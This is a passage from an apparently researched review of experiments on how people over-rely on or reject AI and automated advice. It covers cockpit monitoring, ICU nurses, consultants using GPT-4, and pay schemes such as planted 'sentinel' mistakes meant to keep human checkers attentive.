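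| Altered perception | Looks at the case, but sees it differently because of the advice | She gets cases wrong that she would have got right alone, without working any less |
| Overconfidence or pride | Prefers her own answer, because she overrates it or wants to look capable | She rejects good advice, and may even work harder |

Overconfidence and pride explain why people reject an AI's right answers, while the other three factors explain why they accept its wrong ones. The same person can make both mistakes, as the recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate probably did.

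### Watching automation for failures

Much of the early evidence comes from simulated cockpits. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the researchers measured how many of those they caught. The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, was constantly high or constantly low for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

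After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people using one with changing reliability. The researchers called this complacency.

The experiment mainly compared steady automation with changing automation, and some of the steady automation was poor, although people often take the result to show that people relax when automation is good. Participants could have been saving effort sensibly. Someone who has learned how often a steady machine fails can settle on checking it rarely, but she has reason to keep checking one that changes. The changes may also have recaptured attention that would otherwise have wandered.

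When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This is a problem for any theory in which reliable automation dulls people's judgment, because it should have done so here too. The result fits well with people sensibly saving effort, since someone with nothing else to do saves little by not looking at a gauge. It fits lapses of attention almost as well, if competition from other tasks causes the lapses.

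Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested the effect of reliability more directly. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. The more reliable the automation was, the more they trusted it and the worse they monitored it. Monitoring also got worse as people gained experience with the system, and it was worse on more demanding displays. Bailey's doctoral dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (2004), seems to describe the same two studies. It also reports that people who expressed more trust in automation were poorer monitors overall.

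These results are good evidence that people catch fewer failures when failures are rarer, but they don't show that misplaced trust is the reason. More reliable automation deserves more trust, and rare events are hard to spot even when people are paying attention. Part of the research tested whether people would notice a single failure over three sessions. Someone who has seen nothing go wrong for that long has a good reason to look less often. The effect of demanding displays is also ambiguous, because they both use up attention and make checking take more effort.

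Something similar happens when the machine gives an alert and the person has to decide whether it is right. In *System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring*, people responded to a system's alerts about simulated heart-rate tracings. The system had low reliability, had high reliability or made just one error. Nobody in the single-error group rejected the wrong alert, but each person had only one chance to catch a mistake.

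Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't cure it. They also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, their term for the mistakes people make when they rely on an imperfect decision aid. They consider attention central to both problems.

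The failure of instructions to make people check is some evidence for lapses, since people who understand that they should check and still don't may be unable to keep it up. But someone who had decided that checking wasn't worth the effort might also ignore an instruction, because it doesn't make checking easier or the system's failures more common.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined 18 experiments to compare systems that did more or less of the work. More automation improved performance and reduced workload when the automation worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more of it coped worse, especially if it had chosen actions for them as well as analysed information. A recruiter who sees "interview" or "reject" is therefore in a riskier position than one who sees a summary of the CV, even if both systems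 are equally accurate.

### When is a low rate of checking too low?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to researchers inferring complacency from missed failures. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), they argued that an operator is complacent only if she checks less often than the best strategy requires. Even someone who divides her attention perfectly will miss some failures, because she can't look everywhere at once.

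A small example shows how much the best rate of checking can vary. Suppose an operator can glance at a gauge once a minute, and she loses 1 point on another task each time she does. In one minute out of 20, the gauge shows a failure that the automation has missed, and she loses 50 points if she overlooks it.

| How often the automation misses a failure | Cost of overlooking it | Average saving from a glance | Best rate of checking |
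|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 20 minutes | 50 points | 2.5 points | Every minute |
| Once in 200 minutes | 50 points | 0.25 points | Never |
| Once in 200 minutes | 500 points | 2.5 points | Every minute |

With the better automation and the less serious failures, the operator should stop looking, even though she will then miss every failure. With the more serious failures, she would be complacent if she looked only four minutes out of five, even though she would catch 80% of them. The detection rate alone therefore can't show whether someone is complacent. A researcher also has to know how serious a missed failure is compared with doing worse on the other tasks, and whether the operator has had enough time to learn how often failures happen.

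Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to apply the objection. They worked out the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and compared it with what people had done in an earlier experiment. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which can happen when the penalty for failures is large enough. In the example, an operator who would lose 500 points should look every minute whether failures come once in 20 minutes or once in 200.

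By this standard, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored badly. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson consider inconsistent with complacency. If growing trust had made people careless, they should have moved further from the best strategy as the sessions went on. They may instead have started with a poor idea of where to look and gradually improved. The analysis is a good reason to doubt that everyone who monitors badly is complacent, though it depends on the penalties the model assigns to looking and missing.

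The objection also applies to modern AI advice. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers can compare people's accuracy with the AI's, but they can't say what rate of checking would have been best without assigning a value to people's time.

### Nurses misled by an AI's predictions

Some people seem to make mistakes even when they don't skip anything. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods describe their test of 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked with no AI, with an AI's estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with AI annotations highlighting relevant data in the patient's vital signs, or with both.

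The study measured performance by how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were at their best, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

A fall of more than 100% sounds impossible, but it makes sense if the measure is the gap between two average ratings. Suppose that without AI, nurses rate emergencies 3 points higher than other cases. The best predictions would widen this gap to between 4.6 and 5 points. The worst would leave a gap of about 0.1 points or reverse it, so that nurses were up to 0.6 points more concerned about patients who were not in danger. (The 3-point starting gap is invented.)

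Morey, Rayo and Woods argue that the AI changed how the nurses thought about the patients. They say that lack of effort was not the cause, and that the nurses weren't consciously leaving the decision to the AI. Their main evidence is a follow-up analysis suggesting that the nurses couldn't reliably tell whether the predictions were right.

That evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. Someone who barely looks at the vital signs won't recognise a wrong prediction either, and the article gives no measure of effort, such as the time spent on each case. Two other results support their view better. Nurses without AI easily handled some of the cases that nurses with misleading predictions got wrong, so checking those cases shouldn't have taken much effort. Annotations alone also had a similar but smaller effect, although they gave nurses no prediction to copy. Highlighting some of the data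 may have drawn attention away from the rest, but nurses could also have read only the highlighted data to save effort.

It is also unclear how much of the nurses' behavior was a mistake. If an AI is usually right, a nurse should let its predictions influence her, even though she will then do worse when they are most misleading. The experiment shows how much harm a bad prediction can do, but the average effect depends on how common such predictions are. If every prediction were either as good as the best or as bad as the worst, the AI would help on average once the good ones outnumbered the bad ones by a little over two to one. Morey, Rayo and Woods reply that averages are the wrong test in intensive care, where frequent small gains may not make up for a rare disaster. That is a good argument for testing nurses with wrong predictions before a hospital buys an AI, whatever the psychological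 cause of the errors.

If advice changes what people notice, it should help to let them study the situation before they see the advice. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested this with a simulated Mars landing. Participants decided whether to go ahead with a trajectory that an AI had proposed. The AI's assessment of the trajectory was always right in one phase and right 60% of the time in the other, with 90 people in each. Some participants first saw information about satellites, dust storms and the craft's angle of entry. They made better judgments before and after seeing the AI's assessment, and they were better at recognising the conditions in which the AI failed.

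This is encouraging for designers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of altered perception. The comparison group never saw the extra information, so the other participants may have done better because they knew more, regardless of the order in which they learned it.

### Cognitive surrender

Chatbots let people adopt a complete answer without working on the problem. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for when people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny, in place of their own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish this from deliberately handing a task to a tool, as people do with a calculator.

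The three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, used short reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to give either the right answer or a wrong one. In the first experiment, compared with working without AI, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though some of its answers were wrong.

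The researchers controlled which answers were wrong, so the fall in accuracy is strong evidence of over-reliance, even in the strict sense used here. People accepted the chatbot's mistakes on questions they would often have got right alone. The evidence about why is weaker. Someone who has found chatbots reliable at simple puzzles might reasonably skip the check and feel more confident after reading the answer. To show that people surrendered rather than made a sensible choice, an experiment would have to find that they kept accepting answers even when they had good reason to expect mistakes and checking was worth the effort to them.

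### Workers who rejected good advice because someone was watching

The experiments in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) are the clearest test of any of the four explanations, because they vary people's concern about their image and leave the AI unchanged. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online job platform, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as "bear" and "truck". The freelancers chose a category, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then keep their answer or switch to the AI's. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

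The job paid $10, and Almog told the workers that 30% of them would get a second job at double the pay, based partly on a score from a human-resources specialist. For a randomly chosen third of the workers, the specialist would see only how accurate they were. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers that the specialist had been told to judge who would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI, so they had no official reason to avoid using it.

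| | Reliance on AI hidden | Reliance on AI visible |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Seconds spent on the first answer | 21.3 | 23.4 |

Making reliance visible reduced workers' willingness to switch and the accuracy of their final decisions. Both effects are significant at the 1% level. These workers also spent about 10% more time, the usual proxy for effort, on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. The increase in time is significant only at the 10% level.

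Almog found no sign that workers with visible reliance chose more carefully when to follow the AI. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches in the decisions of workers with hidden reliance, their improvement over their first answers fell from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points. Workers with visible reliance improved by 20.3 points, about what they would have gained by rejecting the extra advice at random.

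Workers harmed their own accuracy even though the specialist would judge them on it. A possible reason comes from a choice they made after the task, when they picked which strength they wanted Almog's public feedback to mention. Among workers who thought the feedback would reveal how much they had used the AI, 25.8% chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 11.9% when it wouldn't reveal this. Almog concludes that workers fear looking unsure of themselves. But the group that expected its AI use to be revealed also read in the instructions that heavy reliance might worry future employers and that the chosen sentence could help, which may have prompted some of the difference.

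The fear had some basis. Almog later rehired some of the workers and had them rate one another, with pay that depended on how accurate their partner would be. They took off about 0.36 points for each percentage point of AI reliance and added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy. Three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good record on Upwork did not change how much they used the AI.

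A worker who expects this penalty may be sensible to ignore good advice, because she wants to be rehired. Almog's earlier experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, removed that motive by offering its 220 participants a bonus only for a correct answer. Almog required all of them to join a short video call at the end, and half knew that the call would compare their use of the AI with other people's. That half was 2.7 points less accurate than the other, the same loss as on Upwork. People therefore seem to care how their reliance on AI looks even when hiding it earns them no money.

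Image concerns explain only part of the under-response on Upwork. Workers would have been right 85% of the time if they had always switched to the AI's answer. Those whose reliance on the AI was visible fell 8.6 percentage points short of that, and visibility accounts for 2.7 of those points, or just under a third. Workers still fell 5.9 points short when nobody would see how often they used the AI.

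Overconfidence probably explains much of the rest. When a worker and the AI disagreed, the AI was right at least two-thirds of the time and the worker less than a fifth of the time, according to a new calculation from Almog's published averages. Yet workers whose reliance on the AI was hidden kept their own answer in 36% of disagreements. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also gave too much weight to their own research. Some of Almog's workers may also have wanted to prove something to themselves, which the experiment can't distinguish from an honest mistake about their own ability.

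### What would separate the remaining explanations?

Almog's experiments separate image concerns from the other explanations because they randomly varied who would see people's reliance on the AI, while keeping the AI and the images the same. No experiment described here isolates sensible saving, lapses or altered perception in this way. These three explanations predict many of the same mistakes, and a change in the AI's reliability can affect all of them at once.

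Varying the consequences of a mistake would help to distinguish sensible decisions to save effort from lapses of attention. If people look more often when missing a failure has worse consequences, they have at least some control over their checking. If they say they will look every minute but eye tracking shows that they don't, their attention has lapsed. The cockpit experiments show that competing tasks matter, but they don't separate the two explanations, because people with other tasks have to give up more to check and are also more likely to forget.

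Testing for altered perception requires a different method, because a person whose perception the AI has altered may still look at everything she should. Researchers could ask nurses to study every vital sign before rating a patient, and record whether they did. If a misleading prediction still changed the ratings of nurses who had checked everything, skipped checks couldn't be the reason. Researchers would then have to compare the size of the change with what the AI's past accuracy justified, since even a rational nurse would adjust her rating somewhat towards the prediction.

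People may also stop checking for different reasons in different jobs. Lapses of attention are a more natural explanation for an operator who watches a nearly perfect system for hours, waiting for failures that hardly ever happen. A sensible decision to save effort is a more natural explanation for a recruiter or fact-checker, who gets a new case every minute and must decide how much work to do on it. A remedy that works in a cockpit may therefore do little in an office.

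## Whether paying for accuracy keeps people checking

Paying employees a bonus for right decisions might not prevent effort crowd-out. If the AI is nearly always right, someone who copies it collects nearly all of the bonus without checking anything.

The more reliable an AI becomes, the larger the bonus an employer must offer to keep people checking its output. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of Wharton analysed this problem in 2025 and called it the human–AI contracting paradox.

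### Why the bonus has to grow

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out the problem in a general form. The AI is right with probability A. The worker makes an effort e, which costs her c(e) and gives her a probability q(e) of catching a mistake if there is one. If she earns a bonus b for each right result, her expected payoff is:

b[A + (1 − A)q(e)] − c(e)

Effort earns her something only when the AI is wrong. She therefore works up to the point where a little more effort would cost her as much as it adds to her expected bonus. To sustain a given effort, the bonus has to be:

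b = c′(e) / [(1 − A)q′(e)]

c′(e) is the cost of a little more effort, and q′(e) is how much that effort raises her chance of catching a mistake. Neither depends on the AI's accuracy, A, so a better AI changes the bonus only through the multiplier 1/(1 − A). The multiplier is 4 for an AI that is right 75% of the time, 6.7 at 85% and 100 at 99%.

Suppose that checking a case costs the worker effort worth 10 cents to her, catches 60% of the AI's mistakes and never spoils a right answer. (The dollar examples in this section use invented costs.)

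| AI-alone accuracy | Multiplier | Smallest bonus that makes her check | Mistakes caught per 100 cases | Total bonuses per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4 | $0.67 | 15 | $60 |
| 85% | 6.7 | $1.11 | 9 | $104 |
| 95% | 20 | $3.33 | 3 | $327 |
| 99% | 100 | $16.67 | 0.6 | $1,660 |

Her effort is worth only $10 per 100 cases in every row. The employer pays far more than that because she also earns the bonus on all the cases the AI got right without her.

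When the AI is 99% accurate, $10 worth of effort catches 0.6 mistakes, so checking is worth the effort if a mistake costs the employer more than $16.67. But to get people to check, the employer would have to pay about $2,770 in bonuses for each mistake caught. If a mistake costs $500, for example, checking is worth the effort, but the employer would lose money by paying bonuses for it.

According to an article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational employer might instead delay adopting the AI, rely on it alone and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable one. Choosing a less reliable AI makes sense only if people are very good at checking. If they caught every mistake and each mistake cost $500, the employer would lose $200 per 100 cases with the 95% accurate AI and paid checkers, $500 with the 99% accurate AI alone, and $1,000 with the 99% accurate AI and paid checkers.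 If people catch only 60% of mistakes, the employer never gains by moving to a less accurate AI in the table.

### What the argument takes for granted

The argument assumes that the employer can't see effort. Otherwise it could pay 10 cents for each check and forget about the bonus.

Yin and colleagues also assume that pay can't be negative. Without that limit, an employer with a 99% AI could pay about 17 cents a case and deduct $16.67 for each wrong decision. The worker would have the same reason to check and take home 10 cents a case on average. But one missed mistake would cancel her pay for 100 cases, so few people would accept such a job.

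The worker in the model also knows how accurate the AI is and cares only about money and effort. Real people seem to have other reasons for checking. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment earned 35 cents per correct classification. A search that settled the question would have raised their expected pay by 17.5 cents when the AI gave even odds, but by less than 2 cents when it was 95% confident. Yet they spent only about 40% less time on the AI's most confident estimates than on its least confident ones. Some of that time went on reading the statements, and participants could also win a prize for accurate probabilities, but they probably checked more than the money alone justified.

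Finally, the model leaves out wrongful overrides, in which a worker replaces a correct AI answer with a wrong one. Once the AI is accurate enough, these mistakes can make checking do more harm than good. A rational worker would then not check, however large the accuracy bonus, and the employer shouldn't want her to.

AI can raise the pay needed to get careful work, even if people use its answers only after doing some work themselves. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who always succeeds if she is careful and sometimes succeeds if her work is only passable. To make her careful, the bonus for success must be at least the extra effort of being careful, valued in money, divided by the chance that passable work fails. They assume that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. Suppose passable work fails half the time, and AI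 lowers the effort of careful work from 10 to 8 and that of passable work from 6 to 2. The extra effort of being careful rises from 4 to 6, so the minimum bonus rises from 8 to 12, although both kinds of work have become easier.

In their model, an employer may respond by no longer trying to get careful work and instead offering a lower-paid job that requires less effort. The employer and the worker can both end up worse off than without AI. Colliard and Zhao study a similar problem in finance, where a better AI makes success more likely even if the worker shirks, so she must be paid more to make an effort.

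### Can a cleverer bonus solve the problem?

Yin and colleagues show that checking a random sample of decisions and paying only for those doesn't save money, because the AI is usually right on the sampled cases too. Whenever pay rises in proportion to the number of right answers, the expected payment has to grow at least as fast as 1/(1 − A).

They also prove a result for any pay rule based only on accuracy, such as a prize for exceeding a target. The payment still has to grow without limit as the AI approaches perfect accuracy, but the minimum they establish grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/(1 − A), where A is the AI's accuracy. As accuracy rises from 75% to 99%, 1/(1 − A) grows 25-fold and its logarithm only about threefold.

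Their proof requires a single pay rule to keep people working whatever the AI's error rate. An employer that knows how accurate its AI is can do much better by designing a rule for that AI. With the 99% AI in the example, it could pay about $33 for each batch of 100 cases that contains no mistakes. Someone who checked every case would earn this 67% of the time, and someone who checked none would earn it 37% of the time. That difference is just enough to make $10 of effort worthwhile. The average cost would be about $22 a batch, instead of $1,660. (This is a new calculation, not one from the paper.)

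A careful worker would miss a batch bonus a third of the time through bad luck, and the employer would have to find out whether every decision in the batch was right. The batches would also have to grow as the AI improved. If the AI were right 99.99% of the time, the bonus for a perfect batch of 100 would be about $1,700, and the employer would need batches of roughly 10,000 cases to bring the cost per case back down.

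Yin and colleagues propose a different remedy, which is to make the AI wrong on purpose in a small share of cases, ρ. The employer already knows the right answers to these "sentinel" cases and pays a bonus for each one that the worker corrects. She can't tell which cases they are, so she has to check them all. If she cares about money in proportion to its amount, she now works until:

ρ·b·q′(e) = c′(e)

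If the employer pays for catching planted mistakes, the payment needed to keep people checking is the same whether the AI is right 75% or 99% of the time. In the example, suppose the employer plants a mistake in 5% of cases and pays $3.33 for each one caught. In every 100 cases, the worker catches three of the five planted mistakes and earns $10, which just covers her effort. The employer also has to prepare the cases with planted mistakes and pay for the time people spend on them.

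Sentinels differ from ordinary spot checks because the AI is wrong on all of them. They give people as much reason to check as a less accurate AI would, but missing one causes no real harm. If an AI is 99% accurate and mistakes are planted in 5% of cases, it looks 94% accurate to the worker.

The scheme fails if people can recognise a sentinel before doing any work. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing cases in which the AI made a real mistake that someone later corrected, since these look like its normal mistakes. An employer can also alter correct answers, which is easier on a large scale but may produce mistakes that stand out. Sentinels need only be convincing enough that people think any ordinary case might be one.

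Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only on simulated workers. They used real datasets, including an election survey and protein measurements, and calculated how much an organisation would have to spend on human labels to estimate a quantity with a given precision. The scheme cut the required budget by about 80% for the survey and 70% for the proteins. It still did better than the alternatives when the simulated workers responded to the bonus only a quarter to three-quarters as strongly as the employer expected. But all the simulated workers chose their effort by the rule the model assumes, so the results don't show how people would respond.

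### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airports have planted test cases for years, though not to check on AI. Security officers see very few real weapons, so a system called threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. The officer then learns whether she found the weapon. Schwaninger and Wales trace the basic principle to a 1964 discussion of people who monitored radar or inspected industrial products.

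The consequences for the officers involve training more than pay. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, EU rules require officers at many airports to retrain and pass a test before returning to work if they find too few of the planted weapons. Officers at the European airport in the study found 88% of the planted weapons. The study didn't compare them with officers who never saw any, so it doesn't show whether planting weapons helped.

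*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test. Students searched screens of letters for rare targets, such as a T among Ls. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In the last of four experiments, with 81 students, adding screens that always contained a target raised the share of targets found on the other screens from 68.7% to 74.4%, without increasing false alarms.

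The students took part for course credit and earned nothing extra for finding targets, so planted cases can help without a bonus. Planted cases also helped when students received no feedback on them, probably by making targets seem more common. In an experiment that tracked eye movements, students looked first at letters that resembled the target planted most often, but they didn't look at noticeably more letters before giving up.

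In an experiment with two kinds of target, however, planting only one kind did not help students find the other. This is a serious drawback, because an employer that planted typing errors in an AI's output might only make its workers better at catching typing errors. The workers who checked emissions figures in Beck and colleagues' experiment already caught most typing errors, but missed most mistakes that they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules.

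The evidence from airports is more limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which officers detected more threats at airports that had adopted the system than at airports that hadn't, but performance data are classified and the airports may have differed in other ways. Planted weapons also don't prevent lapses in attention. CASRA (2018), a Swiss airport security research centre, describes a study in which officers with a high workload began to find fewer planted weapons after ten minutes, and the decline then accelerated.

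Officers may be able to recognise some planted images as tests. When Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate a sample of these images, the officers judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The officers knew the images were planted, so they might notice fewer of these problems at work. Still, an organisation that pays people to find planted AI mistakes would have to make the mistakes more convincing than these images.

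### Paying people to think for themselves

Another option is to pay extra for right answers that people reach without the AI. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues argue in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2026) that an ordinary accuracy bonus encourages over-reliance even when people know exactly how accurate they and the AI are. As in Huang and colleagues' model of delegation, someone more accurate than the AI may still take its answer to save effort. At 6p for a right answer, being right 70% of the time instead of 60% earns only 0.6p more per question on average.

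The researchers tested two remedies with 180 people on Prolific. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or sort the image themselves on another screen. The researchers had picked the images so that the AI was right on about half of them.

Sixty people were randomly assigned to each of three pay schemes, all paying at most £1.80. The first group earned 6p per right answer. The second earned 3p per right answer, plus 3p if they had solved the image themselves. The third also earned 3p per right answer, plus 6p if they had solved the image themselves and the AI's confidence was below 50%, as it was for half the images.

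| | Accuracy pay only | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images on which people accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy on completed images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Implied number of right answers | 16.3 | 17.0 | 15.4 |

(The last row is a new calculation from the published averages.)

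Both bonuses made people accept the AI's answer much less often. The exact figures probably exaggerate the change, because the analysis gives most weight to people who almost always or almost never accepted it. Averaging the published results for three types of image gives acceptance rates of 48% without a bonus and 21% and 33% with the two bonuses, which is still a large fall.

Much of the lost reliance on the AI was useful. On images where the AI did better than people, the share of its answers that people accepted fell from 73% to 30% with the bonus on every image, and to 52% with the targeted bonus. On images where people did better than the AI, the share fell only from 22% to 15% with the bonus on every image, and to 13% with the targeted bonus.

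Holstein and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that the targeted bonus improved accuracy and the bonus on every image reduced it. Each difference is about one percentage point, or roughly a tenth of the typical spread between people. In an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60, chance would produce a gap that large more than half the time. The paper's much smaller p-values depend on its method of weighting participants. On the images where people did better than the AI, accuracy was 7.5 points higher with the targeted bonus. This result is more promising, but it could also be due to chance.

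The targeted bonus also slowed people down. They completed about 1.7 fewer images than those paid only for accuracy, and reported a greater mental load. If an unfinished image counts the same as a wrong answer, they did slightly worse overall.

Some people collected the bonus without doing the work. When every image carried the bonus, participants chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% under accuracy pay alone. Many of these answers were probably honest agreement, but some participants wrote that they had "solved" images only for the extra money, which is hard to prevent when the employer can see only the answer.

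The experiment didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so it doesn't test the contracting paradox. Every group was paid for accuracy, so the experiment also can't show how much people would have checked without that pay.

### Pay, a worse AI or no person at all

An accuracy bonus isn't enough to keep AI assistance from reducing people's effort. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could earn up to $20 for accuracy, but still spent less time with the better AI than with the weaker one. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers also had a bonus, and still worked less when the AI was confident. Neither experiment varied the bonus, so effort might have fallen further without it. Beck and colleagues did vary it, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference. Holstein and colleagues cite earlier research on online work that found performance pay improved quality only on tasks where more effort produces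 better answers.

Buying a less accurate AI is a poor substitute for better pay, because it makes checking more rewarding only by producing more real mistakes, some of which people will miss. Planted mistakes give people the same reason to check without adding real ones, so they should be the first thing to try if people accept too much of the AI's advice. But they could make things worse if people already reject too much good advice, as the recruiters with the better AI did. Someone who keeps finding planted mistakes may start to distrust right answers too, a risk that Yin and colleagues' model leaves out.

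For many routine decisions, the best choice is to let the AI decide alone. If catching a mistake takes more effort than preventing it is worth, no pay scheme can make checking worthwhile. An employer can also let the AI decide only some cases alone, as in the fact-checking experiment, where it decided the cases it was confident about. This also makes pay more effective. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time overall but only 65% of the time on the tenth of cases it flags as uncertain. The bonus multiplier is 20 if people check everything, but about 3 if they check only the flagged cases. The article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative similarly recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know what to check.

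If people check only the flagged cases, the AI in the example will still be wrong on about one in sixty of the others. Where one of those mistakes could kill a patient, an employer may have to keep someone checking even the cases where the AI is confident. Planting mistakes that closely resemble the AI's real ones is probably a cheaper way to keep that person checking than paying a bonus for every right answer.

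## Experiments with consultants, data analysts, managers and translators

While a recruiter can only accept or reject an AI's recommendation to interview someone, a consultant who asks an AI for a memo can submit it unchanged, rewrite half of it, or take one idea and write her own. Three large experiments on work like the consultant's measured the quality of the finished document and how long people took to produce it. None found that people did worse work with a better AI, but in one, people using the strongest models did worse work than those models did alone.

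### Consultants at BCG

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, worked with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consultancy, to test GPT-4 with 758 of its consultants. They used the version available in April 2023 and first released their results that September. They randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after training that used videos and documents to explain how to write good prompts.

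About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe. They answered up to 18 questions, from listing ten ideas to drafting a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 could produce good answers to such questions from simple prompts.

The other 373 consultants worked on a business case that the researchers had designed to mislead GPT-4. A fictional clothing company had three brands, for men, women and children, and its chief executive wanted to know which to invest in to increase revenue. Consultants had to recommend one in a memo of 500 to 750 words, using a spreadsheet of financial data and interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews pointed to a different brand. Given the instructions and all the material, GPT-4 tended to recommend the wrong brand.

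| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe questions: quality (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe questions: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe questions: minutes to reach the last one | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Business case: share who chose the right brand | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Business case: persuasiveness and coherence (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

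GPT-4 greatly improved the consultants' work on the shoe questions. Specialists in shoe design later regraded the answers and found even larger gains. Consultants who had done worse on an unaided warm-up task improved by 43%, compared with 17% for the rest, although people who do badly once tend to do better the next time anyway.

On the business case, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand than consultants without it, averaging over those with and without training. The abstract's wording is "19% less likely", but the relative fall is about 23%. A 95% confidence interval for the difference, newly calculated from the published results, runs from about 11 to 28 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The consultants also had good reason to try, because taking part counted towards their annual bonus, the worst 5% lost that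 credit, and supervisors were told about the best 20%.

This is clear evidence of over-reliance in the strict sense. GPT-4 was assigned at random, so about 84% of the consultants who used it would have chosen the right brand without it. At least 19 in every 100 GPT-4 users therefore made a mistake they would have avoided on their own.

Still, most consultants with GPT-4 got the case right. If GPT-4 always recommended the wrong brand, 71% of the consultants without training and 60% of those with it caught the mistake. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because some consultants may have got the right answer from GPT-4 with a better prompt and had no mistake to catch. By comparison, the medical students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment caught only 22% of prescribing errors when the alert system failed. Falling asleep at the wheel, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues connect to the result,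 describes at most a minority of these consultants.

Consultants with GPT-4 finished 7 to 11 minutes sooner, but this doesn't show that they thought less about the case. Typing a 600-word memo at 40 words a minute takes 15 minutes, so the whole saving could have come from less typing.

GPT-4 also made the wrong memos more convincing. Graders who didn't know which brand was right rated each memo for clarity, coherence and persuasiveness. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored about 1.5 points higher than those without it. A manager who read the memo without redoing the analysis would therefore have had less reason to suspect a mistake, and many firms rely on that kind of review to catch mistakes.

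### What the BCG experiment can and can't show

The experiment can't show a reversal, because it randomly varied whether people had an AI, not how accurate the AI was. Comparing the two kinds of task can't show one either, because everyone with an AI used the same version of GPT-4.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that people can become too reliant on an AI because it does so well on related tasks. That is plausible, but each consultant did only one kind of task. Those working on the business case had not just seen GPT-4 answer the 18 questions about shoes, so any excessive trust must have come from the training, from earlier use of ChatGPT or from how good the memo looked.

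The size of the loss also depends on a single task, which the researchers chose after trying several versions because consultants did it well and GPT-4 did it badly. The 19 points therefore measure how much harm a wrong answer did, not how often consultants would meet one. GPT-4 is also several generations old. A current model would probably choose the right brand, so a researcher repeating the experiment would have to find a harder case. People may still respond the same way when a fluent AI is wrong.

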